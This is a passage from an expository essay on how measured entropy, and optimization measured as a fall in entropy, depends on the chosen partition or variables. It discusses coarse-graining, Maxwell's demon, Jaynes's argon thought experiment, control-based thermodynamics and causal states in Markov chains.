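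The measured fall also depends on when the observer applies the partition. Lavis distinguishes two procedures. The first follows the exact distribution and groups it into cells only to calculate entropy, so the entropy can fall. The second replaces the distribution with its evened-out version, lets that evolve, and evens it out again. Entropy then never falls, but the result depends on how often the step is repeated. In the card example, evening out over neighbouring pairs after the first shuffle makes all eight positions equally likely, and the second shuffle leaves them so. The entropy stays at 3 bits, although someone who turned over the cards would find the ace in one of only four positions. An observer who wants to detect optimization has to use the first procedure, because the second erases the information that a fall requires.

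According to Lavis, J. M. Blatt used spin echoes in 1959 to argue against coarse-graining. Blatt held that coarse-graining rests on the claim that fine measurements are impracticable, and that the echo refutes this claim because experimenters can control the microscopic state with macroscopic equipment. Lavis replies that the cells set the scale at which a distribution counts as uniform and don't represent the limits of anyone's instruments. Some choice of scale is unavoidable because no collection of separate points is uniform at every scale. Lavis thus defends coarse-graining as a concept but concedes that the boundary between small and large scales, on which the measured fall in entropy depends, is partly arbitrary.

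### When every cell has one successor

John Wentworth and David Lorell prove in *Generalized Stat Mech* that some partitions don't allow a fall in entropy. They assume that microstates evolve reversibly, that each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate at a time, and that each macrostate determines the next.

Let cell A contain n microstates, and let B be its successor. Because cells evolve deterministically, all n microstates move into B. Because microstates evolve reversibly, they arrive at n different places. B therefore contains at least n microstates:

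V(B) ≥ V(A), so log₂ V(B) ≥ log₂ V(A)

In a continuous space, Liouville's theorem takes the place of counting. The proof doesn't require equilibrium, conservation of energy or equally likely microstates.

The result also holds for an observer who is unsure of the starting cell. If several cells lead to B, the probability of B is the sum of their probabilities, and its volume is at least the sum of their volumes. Merging cells or adding volume never lowers observational entropy, so S can't fall for any starting distribution, even one with hidden information. Entropy can fall only if at least one cell splits. In the card example, the cell of even positions splits, since 0 and 2 move to even positions while 4 and 6 move to odd ones.

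Exact determinism is a very strong condition. Suppose a finite system keeps the same partition throughout and every cell has a single successor. A reversible law reaches every microstate, so every cell must also receive some microstates. Each cell must then map onto a cell of the same size, so entropy can't rise either. Wentworth and Lorell's proof avoids this restriction by letting the macrostates change over time, and they accept that determinism holds only approximately in practice.

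The approximate version is more useful. If a fraction q of the microstates in A move to B, then V(B) ≥ q V(A), and the entropy can fall by at most log₂(1/q) bits. If q is 99 per cent, the largest possible fall is about 0.015 bits. If all the microstates in A are equally likely, the probability of moving to a particular cell that is 20 bits smaller is at most one in a million.

*Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) derives a closely related inequality from the requirement that an experiment be reproducible. An experimenter who controls only a few macroscopic variables starts each run somewhere in a region of state space with volume W. The region keeps its volume as it evolves. If every run is to end in the same macrostate, that macrostate must contain the whole evolved region, so its volume is at least W. The spin echo doesn't contradict this. Just before the second pulse the nuclei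 show no magnetization, but because of the first pulse they are confined to a much smaller region than the macrostate with no magnetization.

Determinism fails whenever something microscopic affects a macroscopic outcome. *Generalized Stat Mech* gives a roulette wheel and a Geiger counter as examples. When the counter clicks, the macrostate carries more information about the microstate, so entropy may fall. One proposed fix, a version of Landauer's principle, replaces determinism with the assumption that the number of possible macrostates can't increase. Wentworth and Lorell object that it sometimes does, for example when crystals form in a solution and each crystal's orientation becomes a new macroscopic variable.

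Daniel C rules out an expected fall in total entropy under the weaker condition that the partition is Markovian, meaning that the present cell alone determines the probabilities of future cells. The partition into even and odd positions in the card example isn't Markovian. Half the positions in each cell lead to even positions and half to odd ones, so a forecast from the present cell alone would give the ace a 50% chance of landing in an even position, when it is in fact certain to do so.

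### Ignoring the rest of the world

In Flint's picture, a closed system moves from a broad basin to a small target set. Liouville's theorem rules this out if "small" means small in phase-space volume. The set of microstates reached from the basin has the same volume as the basin, so any target set that contains them all is at least as large.

When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, friction turns its energy into heat, which the molecules of the ground can share in an enormous number of ways. With those molecules included, "ball at the bottom" covers at least as much phase space as the states that led to it, so the ball is not a counterexample. The set is small only in terms of the ball's position. *The ground of optimization* considers two refinements for systems that eventually run down, supplying power from outside or considering only a limited period. Outside power could permit a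 real contraction, because the system would no longer be isolated. Limiting the period makes no difference here, because phase-space volume is constant over any period.

Describing only the ball is itself a coarse-graining of the whole system. Each cell contains all the microstates in which the ball is in a certain state, whatever the rest of the world is doing. If X is the state of the part we describe and the rest has R possible microstates, every cell includes R microstates for each state of X, and the formula becomes

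S = H(X) + log₂ R

The second term is constant, so when the subsystem's entropy falls, the observational entropy of the whole on this partition falls by the same amount. The card example fits this description too. In binary, the positions run from 000 to 111, and the shuffle moves the first digit to the end, so 011 becomes 110. An observer who records only whether a position is even or odd sees only the last digit. That digit goes from random to certainly 0, while its earlier value moves to the middle digit, which the observer doesn't record.

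The first of Daniel C's three ways to offset such a fall is to release heat into the environment. When a machine sets a random switch to "on", surroundings at temperature T must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat to offset the one-bit fall in the switch's entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The measured entropy falls by one bit if the description covers only the switch, but does not change if it also tracks every molecule of the surroundings.

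Thermodynamic limits remain meaningful despite the dependence on resolution. According to *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025), changing the resolution can make an irreversible process look reversible, or the reverse, but the average work needed to move a system between two thermal states defined at the chosen resolution is always at least the difference in their free energy.

The second possibility is that the entropy goes into the agent's memory. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that operates a small door between two halves of a container of gas, letting particles pass to the right but not to the left until they are all on the right. The final arrangement of the gas is the same whether a particle started on the right or came through the door. Because the laws of physics are reversible, something else must preserve that difference, and here it is the demon's memory. If 100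 particles were each equally likely to start on either side, the demon needs at least 100 bits of memory to absorb the entropy it removes from their locations.

In the third possibility, the agent uses information it already has about the subsystem. This is easiest to see with a single particle and one bit of memory, if we split the demon's work into two reversible steps. The demon first records which side the particle is on in a blank memory, then moves the particle to the right if the memory reads "left".

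| Stage | Particle (bits) | Memory (bits) | Shared (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | S if we record only the particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with blank memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After moving the particle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The joint entropy of the particle and the memory is the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share. In the second step, the particle's entropy falls by one bit without any increase in the entropy of the memory or the environment, because the demon uses up the shared bit. An observer who added the separate entropies would see the total fall from 2 bits to 1. The spin echo works in the same way, but the correlation is between the directions and positions of the nuclei, and no agent has to learn anything.

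The final column also shows why the demon can lower the entropy. At the start, S is 2 bits and the joint entropy is 1 bit, so one bit of information is hidden, namely that the memory is blank. If the memory were full of random data unrelated to the particle, the joint entropy would already be 2 bits, and no reversible process involving only the particle and the memory could make the particle's side more predictable. The same limit applies to heat, since an environment already equally likely to be in any of its microstates can't absorb more entropy.

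Daniel C treats the demon's unused memory as its remaining capacity to optimize. The demon can extend this capacity if its records contain patterns it can compress, an idea that leads to algorithmic entropy. A partition that covers only the gas leaves out the demon's memory, so two demons that each remove 100 bits from the gas score the same, even if one has room for a million more bits and the other has none.

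## Jaynes's argument that entropy depends on the chosen variables

Physicists faced the problem of partition-dependent entropy long before anyone measured optimization in bits. Grad (1961) wrote that the proper choice of entropy depends on a person's interests, the phenomena under study, the available precision and the method of description. He blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief that there is only one entropy. E. T. Jaynes similarly argued that entropy depends on the variables chosen to describe a system, and later added a thought experiment in which two people assign different entropies to the same gas and can extract different amounts of work from it.

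### One crystal, several entropies

Thermodynamics describes an object by a few quantities that an experimenter can measure or control, such as temperature, pressure and volume. Entropy is a function of those quantities. An experimenter can find how much it changes without referring to atoms, by heating or compressing the object slowly, dividing each portion of heat supplied by the temperature at which it enters, and adding up the results.

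We can describe the same object with more than one list of variables. Jaynes gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, which develops an electric polarization when squeezed. In one set of experiments, we might work with temperature, pressure and volume, and the measured entropy is a function of temperature and pressure. In another set on the same crystal, we might work with temperature, one component of strain and one component of polarization, and the entropy is a function of those three. Jaynes concludes that asking for the entropy of the crystal makes no sense until someone specifies the variables that define its state. Entropy belongs to a "thermodynamic system", meaning an object together with a list of variables, and one crystal corresponds to many such systems.

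Each list of variables partitions phase space into cells, where two microstates share a cell if they agree on every variable in the list. The entropy of a cell is k log W, where W is its volume in phase space. Two experimenters using different lists can place the same microstate in cells of different sizes, and so assign it different entropies, without either making a mistake.

Jaynes answers the objection that each experiment uses only some of the crystal's degrees of freedom, and that the "true" entropy is a function of all of them. There is always another macroscopic quantity that nobody has yet thought to control, so it is unclear where to stop adding variables. If an experimenter specified the position and velocity of every atom, each cell would contain a single microstate. In a model with finitely many microstates, every cell would then have entropy log 1 = 0, which makes the function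 useless as a true entropy.

Jaynes credits the physicist Eugene Wigner with the remark that entropy is "an anthropomorphic concept". People often take this to mean that entropy measures human ignorance about the microstate. Jaynes accepts that reading, but his Rochelle salt argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument uses no probabilities and would work even if matter were not made of atoms.

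### Two kinds of argon

Suppose a thin wall divides a box into equal halves, each containing half a mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the wall lets them mix, and standard thermodynamics gives an entropy increase of nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. Here the increase is 5.76 joules per kelvin. If both halves contain the same gas, removing the wall doesn't change the entropy.

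J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the increase doesn't depend on how much the gases differ. It stays at 5.76 however similar they are, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Later physicists called this the Gibbs paradox, and many thought that only quantum theory could resolve it. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) argues that Gibbs had already explained it. To restore the original state of two different gases, we have to return every molecule to the half it started in. With a single gas, we only have to put the wall back, because all the quantities we observe are then the same as before. The increase drops to zero because "restore" means something different in the two cases, even if the molecules behave the same way.

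To show that this has physical consequences, Jaynes imagines that argon is a mixture of two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 can pass through "whifnium", an undiscovered element, and A1 cannot. Suppose that by chance one half of the box contains pure A1 and the other pure A2. An experimenter who lives before the discovery of whifnium sees argon mix with argon and assigns zero entropy change, which agrees with every measurement possible at the time. A later experimenter, who can prepare pure A1 and A2, assigns an entropy change of nR log 2 to what may be the same process, with every atom following the same path.

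For example, two atoms of each kind can be arranged in six ways with two atoms on each side. The early experimenter counts atoms without distinguishing the kinds, so all six arrangements form one cell, and the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, before and after mixing. The later experimenter also records how many A1 atoms are on the left, which splits the cell into three cells of one, four and one arrangements. For this experimenter, the entropy is zero if both A1 atoms start on the left, and it rises to 2 bits if the gas ends with one atom of each kind on each side. With 50 atoms of each kind, the same calculation gives an increase of 93.7 bits. As the number of atoms grows, the increase approaches one bit per atom, which is nR log 2 expressed in bits.

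The later experimenter can also get work from the mixing. When the wall comes out, a whifnium piston goes in. A2 passes through the piston and reaches the same pressure on both sides, so it exerts no net force. A1 can't pass, so it pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box, drawing in heat from the surroundings to keep its temperature constant. At 300 K, half a mole of A1 does

W₁ = n₁RT log(V/V₁) = 0.5 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 0.86 kJ

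where V₁ is half the box and V the whole. A second piston, made of an equally fictional element that lets A1 through and blocks A2, yields another 0.86 kJ. The total is about 1.7 kJ per mole, which is exactly the temperature times the entropy of mixing that the later experimenter calculated.

Suppose the early experimenter watches this without knowing about the two kinds of argon. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy it started with, so its entropy seems unchanged. But the surroundings have lost 1.7 kJ of heat, all of which has become work. The changes in entropy, in joules per kelvin per mole, are as follows.

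| Process | Experimenter | Argon | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free mixing | Early | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free mixing | Later | +5.76 | 0 | +5.76 |
| Mixing with pistons | Early | 0 | −5.76 | −5.76 |
| Mixing with pistons | Later | +5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |

The early experimenter sees a clear violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The later one sees a reversible process, and can return the argon and the surroundings to their original states by using the 1.7 kJ to push the pistons back. A third person, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, could produce the same apparent violation for the later experimenter.

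Jaynes therefore restates the second law to say that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it, though someone who manipulates another variable may well do so. An experimenter who sees an apparent violation should look for a missing variable before announcing a discovery. Someone who knows about whifnium can still use the old variables, with zero entropy of mixing, and get correct predictions for every experiment that doesn't involve the new pistons.

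Jaynes notes that something very close to this story happened when isotopes (atoms of one element with different masses) were discovered. He adds that textbooks disagreed about whether to include the entropy of mixing them.

### Choosing variables and blurring a distribution

Jaynes rejects the use of coarse-graining to prove the second law. The entropy of the exact probability distribution over microstates, called the Gibbs entropy, stays constant in an isolated system. Many physicists had therefore tried to prove the second law by averaging the distribution over small cells of phase space and showing that the entropy of the averaged distribution rises. Jaynes objects that this rise comes only from the averaging, which he calls artificial. The averaged and exact distributions predict the same values for the macroscopic quantities that determine the measured entropy, so the difference between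 their entropies depends only on how someone chose to average.

Suppose our only instrument for the deck of eight cards shows whether the ace is in the top half (positions 0 to 3) or the bottom half. After one perfect shuffle, averaging the distribution over neighbouring pairs gives an entropy of 3 bits, while averaging over {0,2}, {1,3}, {4,6} and {5,7} gives 2 bits. The exact distribution and both averaged ones give the instrument a 50% chance of showing "top", so we couldn't use its readings to determine which entropy is right.

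Jaynes's own proof leaves the distribution alone. Many distributions agree with a given average energy, and one of them, the canonical distribution, has the greatest Gibbs entropy. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* credits Gibbs with the idea of fixing the average values of macroscopic quantities in this way, instead of their actual values. Jaynes shows that the greatest Gibbs entropy equals the entropy that experimenters measure. Write S_G for the Gibbs entropy and S_e for the measured entropy of a thermally insulated system that starts and ends in equilibrium:

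S_e(before) = S_G(before) = S_G(after) ≤ S_e(after)

The first equality holds because the system starts in equilibrium, where the canonical distribution describes it. The second follows from Liouville's theorem. The inequality holds because the evolved distribution is consistent with the new energy, so its entropy can't exceed the maximum for that energy. The choice of variables affects the argument only through this maximum. Measuring the polarization as well would add a constraint, which would lower the maximum or leave it unchanged.

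The two approaches can lead to the same formula. If we know only the probability of each cell, the distribution with the greatest entropy is uniform within every cell, and its entropy is the observational entropy that Šafránek and colleagues define. Jaynes objects to averaging over cells that correspond to nothing anyone measures. Choosing an instrument determines the cells. In the card example, the instrument distinguishes only the top half of the deck from the bottom half. If the ace starts somewhere in the top half, a shuffle raises the entropy on that partition from 2 bits to 3.

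### The melting ice cube

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that the subjective view of entropy can't be right about physical processes. Ice melts because entropy increases, so if entropy measures what an observer doesn't know, then "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which they call absurd. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, make the same point about heat. Heat flowed from hot bodies to cold ones before humans existed, and it does so in distant stars, so nobody's beliefs can be part of the explanation.

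Shalizi and Moore don't think that macrostates are purely objective either. If they were, only one level of description would be correct, but physicists have successfully tested both thermodynamics, which uses totals and averages for a whole system, and hydrodynamics, which uses densities that vary from place to place. Shalizi and Moore propose starting from the observer's variables and refining them until they predict their own future.

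*Entropy and Temperature*, a LessWrong essay that follows Jaynes, argues that entropy and temperature are in the mind because entropy is a function of probabilities and probability is in the mind. The essay quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a glass of hot water is cold, in a thermodynamic sense, to someone who knows the state of every molecule, because that person could extract electricity from the water and leave an ice cube behind. This conflates knowing the molecules' states with being able to use that knowledge. Someone who knows every molecule's position and velocity but has only a kettle and a thermometer can't get any electricity out of the water.

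Neumaier takes the opposite extreme in *Entropy and knowledge*, arguing that calculating the entropy of water in equilibrium doesn't use anyone's knowledge as an input, and that we need knowledge only to decide whether the equilibrium description applies. That is correct once someone has chosen the variables, but the argon example concerns two people who choose different variables.

Jaynes has a better answer than "entropy is in the mind". In 1965 he described the volume W in two ways. It measures our ignorance of the microstate when we know only the macroscopic variables, and it measures the experimenter's "degree of control" over the microstate when those are the only variables the experimenter can manipulate. In the argon example, Jaynes says that the later experimenter's greater knowledge corresponds exactly to a greater ability to control the process. Whether a laboratory has a whifnium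 piston is a physical fact. If its owner forgets about an ice cube on the bench, neither the ice nor the equipment changes. (Algorithmic entropy, which uses the length of a program in place of a person's ignorance, offers another way out.)

### Entropy relative to means of control

Wallace (2023) develops this answer into a general theory in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treating thermodynamics as an account of what an agent can do to a system with a given set of operations. Wallace credits Wayne Myrvold with the idea that different levels of control lead to different versions of thermodynamics.

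In Wallace's framework, a coarse-graining J replaces each probability distribution ρ with a smoother one that has the same average energy and at least as much Gibbs entropy. The smoothing removes details that the agent's operations can't exploit, and nobody has to carry it out physically. The entropy relative to J is the Gibbs entropy of the smoothed distribution, S_J(ρ) = S_G(Jρ). An operation C is compatible with J if smoothing the distribution before the operation makes no difference to the smoothed result, so that JCρ = JCJρ. For a compatible operation that preserves phase-space volume,

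S_J(Cρ) = S_G(JCρ) = S_G(JCJρ) ≥ S_G(CJρ) = S_G(Jρ) = S_J(ρ)

The second equality is the compatibility condition. The inequality holds because smoothing never lowers the Gibbs entropy, and the equality after it holds because C preserves volume. An agent who has only compatible operations therefore cannot lower the entropy relative to J.

When the cells are the even and odd positions, the perfect shuffle fails the compatibility test, because smoothing before the shuffle erases the information that the ace is in the top half. This is how the shuffle could lower the entropy by one bit. Whifnium pistons also fail the test when the coarse-graining treats A1 and A2 alike.

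Wallace gives an example with real materials, in which two boxes at the same temperature and pressure contain different isotopes of chlorine. If one agent's equipment can tell the isotopes apart and another's can't, the first agent can appear to the second to cool the gases miraculously. Even the first agent can't do this if the isotopes are fully mixed from the start.

On this account, information lowers entropy only if it concerns something the agent can control. Suppose all N particles of a gas happen to be in one part of their box. Knowing this doesn't help an agent who can only move the walls slowly and wait for equilibrium. But an agent who can quickly insert a partition can trap the gas in that part and extract work by letting it expand slowly against the partition. If the part has volume V′ and the whole box has volume V, the second agent assigns an entropy Nk log(V/V′) lower than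 the first does. Wallace writes that there is "no fact of the matter as to which entropy is correct", and that the agent's means of control determine which one to use.

Lord Kelvin's version of the second law rules out any indefinitely repeatable process that extracts energy from a single large body at constant temperature. Wallace shows that this holds even for an agent who can control every particle. Better control lets an agent use a store of energy that others can't, but not forever. For example, a mole of unmixed argon yields 1.7 kJ once, and to repeat the process someone has to separate A1 from A2 again, which takes at least as much work.

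The control-based account doesn't explain why ice melts. Wallace says that the paper is not about what systems do when left alone. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, similarly warns against confusing the second law, which concerns the exchange of heat and work, with the tendency of isolated systems to settle into equilibrium, which thermodynamics presupposes. On this view, we can use entropy to calculate how much work someone with certain equipment could have obtained while the ice and the warm room came to the same temperature, and how much it would take to freeze the water again. This avoids the absurd conclusion because it doesn't treat ignorance as a cause.

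### Boltzmann's entropy of a single system

Goldstein and colleagues argue that every system has an actual microstate, whether or not anyone knows it. If we divide phase space into cells of microstates that look the same at large scale, the system's Boltzmann entropy is k log W, where W is the volume of the cell containing its microstate.

In a system with very many particles, the cells differ enormously in volume, and the equilibrium cell usually takes up more than 99.99% of the phase space available at a given energy. Nearly all the microstates in a small cell therefore lead into larger cells. An ice cube in a warm room melts because nearly all the microstates that look like this evolve into microstates that look like a puddle, and we never see the few that wouldn't.

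Goldstein and colleagues also object that the subjective view gives wrong values. Suppose that an isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and we think it equally likely that the heater is on or off. After ten minutes, the entropy of the room is S₁ if the heater was off and a higher value, S₃, if it was on. Our probability distribution covers both cases, so its Gibbs entropy is (S₁ + S₃)/2 + k log 2. If S₃ is 100 joules per kelvin above S₁, the Gibbs entropy is about 50 joules per kelvin above S₁, which is wrong in either case. They also reject Šafránek and colleagues' proposal to average entropy over macrostates in quantum mechanics, because it gives an average rather than the system's actual entropy.

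I think the heater is a good objection to equating a room's entropy with the spread of someone's beliefs, but it doesn't refute Jaynes's claim about variables. Temperature is one of the usual variables, so an experimenter who reads the thermometer will assign either S₁ or S₃.

Some of the dispute between followers of Gibbs and followers of Boltzmann is about words. Jaynes proves that "the Boltzmann entropy" is wrong whenever forces between particles affect a fluid's thermodynamic properties, but he uses that name for a formula that includes only the distribution of single particles and neglects those forces. Goldstein and colleagues agree that this formula suits only dilute gases. Both sides accept k log W, and for large systems in equilibrium the Gibbs and Boltzmann entropies agree almost exactly.

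The deeper disagreement is about whether entropy belongs to a probability distribution or to a single system. Brown and Mackey (2015) find it curious and disturbing that experimenters measure single systems, yet a sensible equilibrium entropy comes from Gibbs's method, which considers an infinite collection of imaginary copies. Myrvold sees no conflict, since someone who says it will probably rain tomorrow is talking about tomorrow's weather, not a collection of imaginary tomorrows. Myrvold considers Boltzmann's entropy useful for following an isolated system towards equilibrium, but not for stating a second law where chance fluctuations are too large to ignore.

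Boltzmann's entropy still depends on a partition. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique definition, so different physicists may choose different variables and different scales. They accept that this makes entropy partly anthropomorphic. Replying to an earlier complaint by Wallace, they deny that it makes entropy subjective, because entropy and its increase are objective once someone has chosen the partition. They add that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows.

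The size of the cells has little effect on the entropy. Making every cell ten times larger adds only 3.3 bits, and a mole of argon at room temperature has more than 10²⁵. The choice of variables matters much more, because the two experimenters disagree by one bit per atom, so their disagreement grows in proportion to the amount of gas. A follower of Boltzmann could insist that the partition distinguish A1 from A2 because they really are different. By the same reasoning, it should also distinguish every undiscovered kind of atom, and no physicist can write down such a partition. Boltzmann's approach therefore removes the observer's beliefs from entropy, but the entropy still depends on which variables the observer chooses, as Jaynes argued.

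### From entropy to optimization

Jaynes's argument applies directly to optimization measured as a fall in entropy. Suppose a machine takes a mole of mixed argon and pushes the pistons back until all the A1 is on the left and all the A2 is on the right. The later experimenter reports that the argon's entropy fell by one bit per atom, or about 6 × 10²³ bits. The early experimenter reports no fall and sees a machine that only turns 1.7 kJ of work into heat. Each is right for their own partition. We can test physically whether the extra bits are useful by giving someone the pistons and seeing whether they can recover the work.

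The heater objection also applies here. If the machine sorts the argon in half of its runs and does nothing in the other half, and we don't know which happened, the entropy of N atoms falls from N bits to about N/2 + 1 bits. That figure describes the machine's performance over many runs, but in any single run the argon is either sorted or not.

The analogy is weaker for the target-size measure, because thermodynamics has no counterpart to a state ordering. Suppose we want A1 on the left and A2 on the right, and rank arrangements by how many atoms are on the correct side. Each atom is equally likely to be on either side in the reference distribution. Only one of the 2ᴺ arrangements is as good as perfect sorting, so perfect sorting scores N bits. If the machine instead puts all the A1 on the right and all the A2 on the left, entropy falls by just as much, and an experimenter with pistons can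 recover just as much work. But this arrangement scores zero because it is the worst possible one. The experimenter can therefore check a claim about entropy by measuring the work, but can't check a target-size score that way.

The ordering also restricts the choice of partition in a way that nothing in the Rochelle salt example does. Neither list of variables for the crystal is better until someone decides what experiments to do. As in the coin example, all correctly weighted partitions that separate better states from worse ones give the same target-size score. The early experimenter's partition puts sorted and mixed argon in the same cell, so it can't express the target and isn't an equally good alternative. Jaynes's conclusion that several answers can be correct at once therefore holds for the fall in entropy, but not for the target-size measure once the target is settled.

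The idea that entropy is relative to means of control is also harder to apply to optimization. In Jaynes's laboratory, the person who chooses the variables also operates the pistons. When we measure how strongly a system optimizes, the observer usually only watches the system act, and may have very different means of control from the system's. If we use the early experimenter's means of control, the sorting machine does nothing, but if we use the machine's own, it removes one bit per atom. The machine's means of control seem the better choice, since they are facts about the system we are measuring, and every observer could in principle agree on them. But we have to find them by studying how the machine's operations move the gas from one state to another, because a list of the observer's variables won't reveal them.

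## Causal states and other partitions derived from the dynamics

A system's dynamics can determine which differences between states are worth recording. A description can merge two microstates without loss if they lead to the same observations from now on, and must otherwise keep them apart. Mathematicians have turned this idea into exact procedures for Markov chains, records of past observations and decision problems. Each procedure returns a single partition, but someone must first choose what to observe.

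### Cells without memory

A Markov chain is a system whose present microstate fixes the probabilities of its next one, regardless of its earlier microstates. If an observer records only which cell of a partition the system is in, the earlier cells often do help predict the next cell, because they give clues about which microstate in the present cell the system occupies. On a Markovian partition the earlier cells don't help, and mathematicians then call the chain lumpable.

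*Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) traces the notion to Kemeny and Snell, who in 1963 proved a necessary and sufficient condition for it. For every pair of cells C and D, all microstates in C must send the same total probability to D:

Σ P(x, y) = Σ P(x′, y), summing over y in D, for all x and x′ in C

If this condition holds, the present cell determines the probability of each next cell, whichever microstate the system occupies. If it fails for some x and x′ in the same cell, the two microstates give different probabilities for the next cell, so no single set of cell-to-cell probabilities is right for both.

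Suppose a system cycles through four states, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 0. Four states can be partitioned in 15 ways, but only three meet the condition that states in the same cell move to the same cell at the next step: all four states in one cell, {0,2} {1,3}, and each state in its own cell. The partition {0,1} {2,3} fails because state 0 moves to state 1, which is in the same cell, while state 1 moves to state 2, which is in the other.

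Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, note that a chain can have several different lumpings, as this one does. Lumpability alone therefore can't single out a partition. The partition with a single cell is always lumpable, because the system stays in that cell with probability 1.

### Refining an observation

To get a unique answer, we can look for the coarsest Markovian partition that preserves a given observation. The procedure has four steps.

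1. Put two microstates in the same cell if they give the same observation.
2. For each microstate, add up the probability of moving to each cell.
3. Split every cell whose members have different totals, keeping together those whose totals all match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new cells until nothing splits.

On the four-state cycle, the outcome depends on the observation.

| Round | Observing "at 0 or not" | Observing even or odd |
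|---|---|---|
| Start | {0} {1,2,3} | {0,2} {1,3} |
| 1 | {0} {1,2} {3} | no change |
| 2 | {0} {1} {2} {3} | no change |

Both columns describe the same system with the same laws. In the first column, state 3 moves to 0 while 1 and 2 don't, so 3 gets its own cell. That separates 1 from 2 as well, because 2 moves into the cell {3} and 1 moves to a state in {1,2}. In the second column, every even state moves to an odd one and every odd state to an even one, so two cells are enough.

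The procedure never splits a cell unnecessarily. Let Q be any Markovian partition that preserves the observation. Each cell of the procedure's initial partition is a union of cells of Q. Two microstates in the same cell of Q send equal probability to every cell of Q, and therefore to every union of those cells, so step 3 keeps them together. The same argument applies in each later round, so the final partition is either Q or coarser than Q.

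Testing every partition is impractical, since even ten states have 115,975 of them. Partition refinement is much faster. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) gives an algorithm with a running time proportional to (m + n) log n for a chain with n states and m possible transitions. The algorithm takes an initial partition as one of its inputs.

The dynamics can sometimes supply the initial partition as well. If we start the procedure from a single cell, it stops immediately, because every microstate sends a total probability of 1 to the whole space. Exact lumpability is a different condition, which compares the probability that states receive. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) shows that refinement from a single cell finds the coarsest partition of this kind, without an initial observation. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all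 move to 0, and 0 stays where it is. State 0 then receives a total of 4 and the others receive nothing, so the procedure separates 0 from the rest even though we did not specify it as a target. Incoming probability can reveal a target only if the system loses information about where it started. Under a reversible law, every microstate has exactly one predecessor and receives a total of 1, so the procedure does not split the single cell.

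Small changes in the transition probabilities can also break exact agreement. According to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022), the chains that are lumpable on any given grouping form a null set, so a chain chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them. If the cycle moves on from state 0 with probability 90% and from state 2 with probability 91%, and otherwise stays put for that step, the even and odd states no longer work as cells. States 0 and 2 separate in the first round and states 1 and 3 in the second, so a difference of one percentage point doubles the number of cells from two to four.

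In practice one would accept small differences in transition probabilities within a cell, but then the partition may not be unique. If three states move on with probabilities of 90%, 91% and 92%, and we tolerate a difference of one percentage point within a cell, the middle state can be grouped with either neighbour. The analyst has to choose the tolerance, and may also have to choose between partitions that satisfy it.

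### Causal states

Refining microstates requires knowing how each one behaves. Usually an observer has only a record of past observations. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since 1989, applies the same idea to such records. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a history as the whole sequence of observations up to the present. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

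ε(h) = { h′ : Pr(future | h′) = Pr(future | h), for every future }

We can find the causal states by considering longer and longer futures. Suppose someone watches the four-state cycle and records only "yes" when it is at 0 and "no" otherwise. To predict the next observation, they only need to separate histories that end in three noes, after which a yes is certain, from all the others. To predict the next two, they must also separate out the histories that end in exactly two noes. To predict the next three, they must also distinguish histories that end in exactly one no from those that end in yes. Considering even longer futures doesn't split these groups further, so there are four causal states, one for each number of steps since the last yes.

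Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no partition of histories leaves less uncertainty about the future than the causal states do, and that no partition that predicts equally well has lower entropy. They also prove that any partition that matches the causal states on both counts is the same partition, except perhaps on a set of histories with probability zero.

The proof uses the fact that putting histories from different causal states in the same cell increases uncertainty about futures of some length. For example, suppose a coin's next toss is 90% likely to be heads after half of all histories and 10% likely after the rest. An observer who keeps the two groups apart has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next toss, while one who merges them expects heads half the time and has 1 bit. A partition that predicts as well as possible can therefore only subdivide the causal states, and subdividing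 a partition never lowers its entropy.

The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process. It measures, in bits, how much an observer has to remember about the past to predict as well as possible. For the cycle observed as "at 0 or not", the four causal states are equally likely and the complexity is 2 bits. For the cycle observed as even or odd, it is 1 bit. For repeated tosses of a fair coin, it is zero, because every history gives the same forecast. The two values for the cycle show that statistical complexity is a property of the stream of observations, not of the system that produces them.

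The theorem concerns futures of every length. If two histories give the same probabilities for the next ten observations but different probabilities for the eleventh, they belong to different causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that someone who needs to forecast only ten steps could merge those states to get a simpler summary that forecasts equally well.

### Histories are not microstates

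Causal states divide histories, while the refinement procedure divides microstates, and the two divisions do not always correspond. Suppose an observer starts watching the cycle without knowing where it is. After one "no", the system could be at 1, 2 or 3. After a second it could be at 2 or 3, and after a third it must be at 3. These sets overlap, so they cannot all be cells of the same partition of microstates. A short history determines a probability distribution over microstates, which the observer updates with each new observation.

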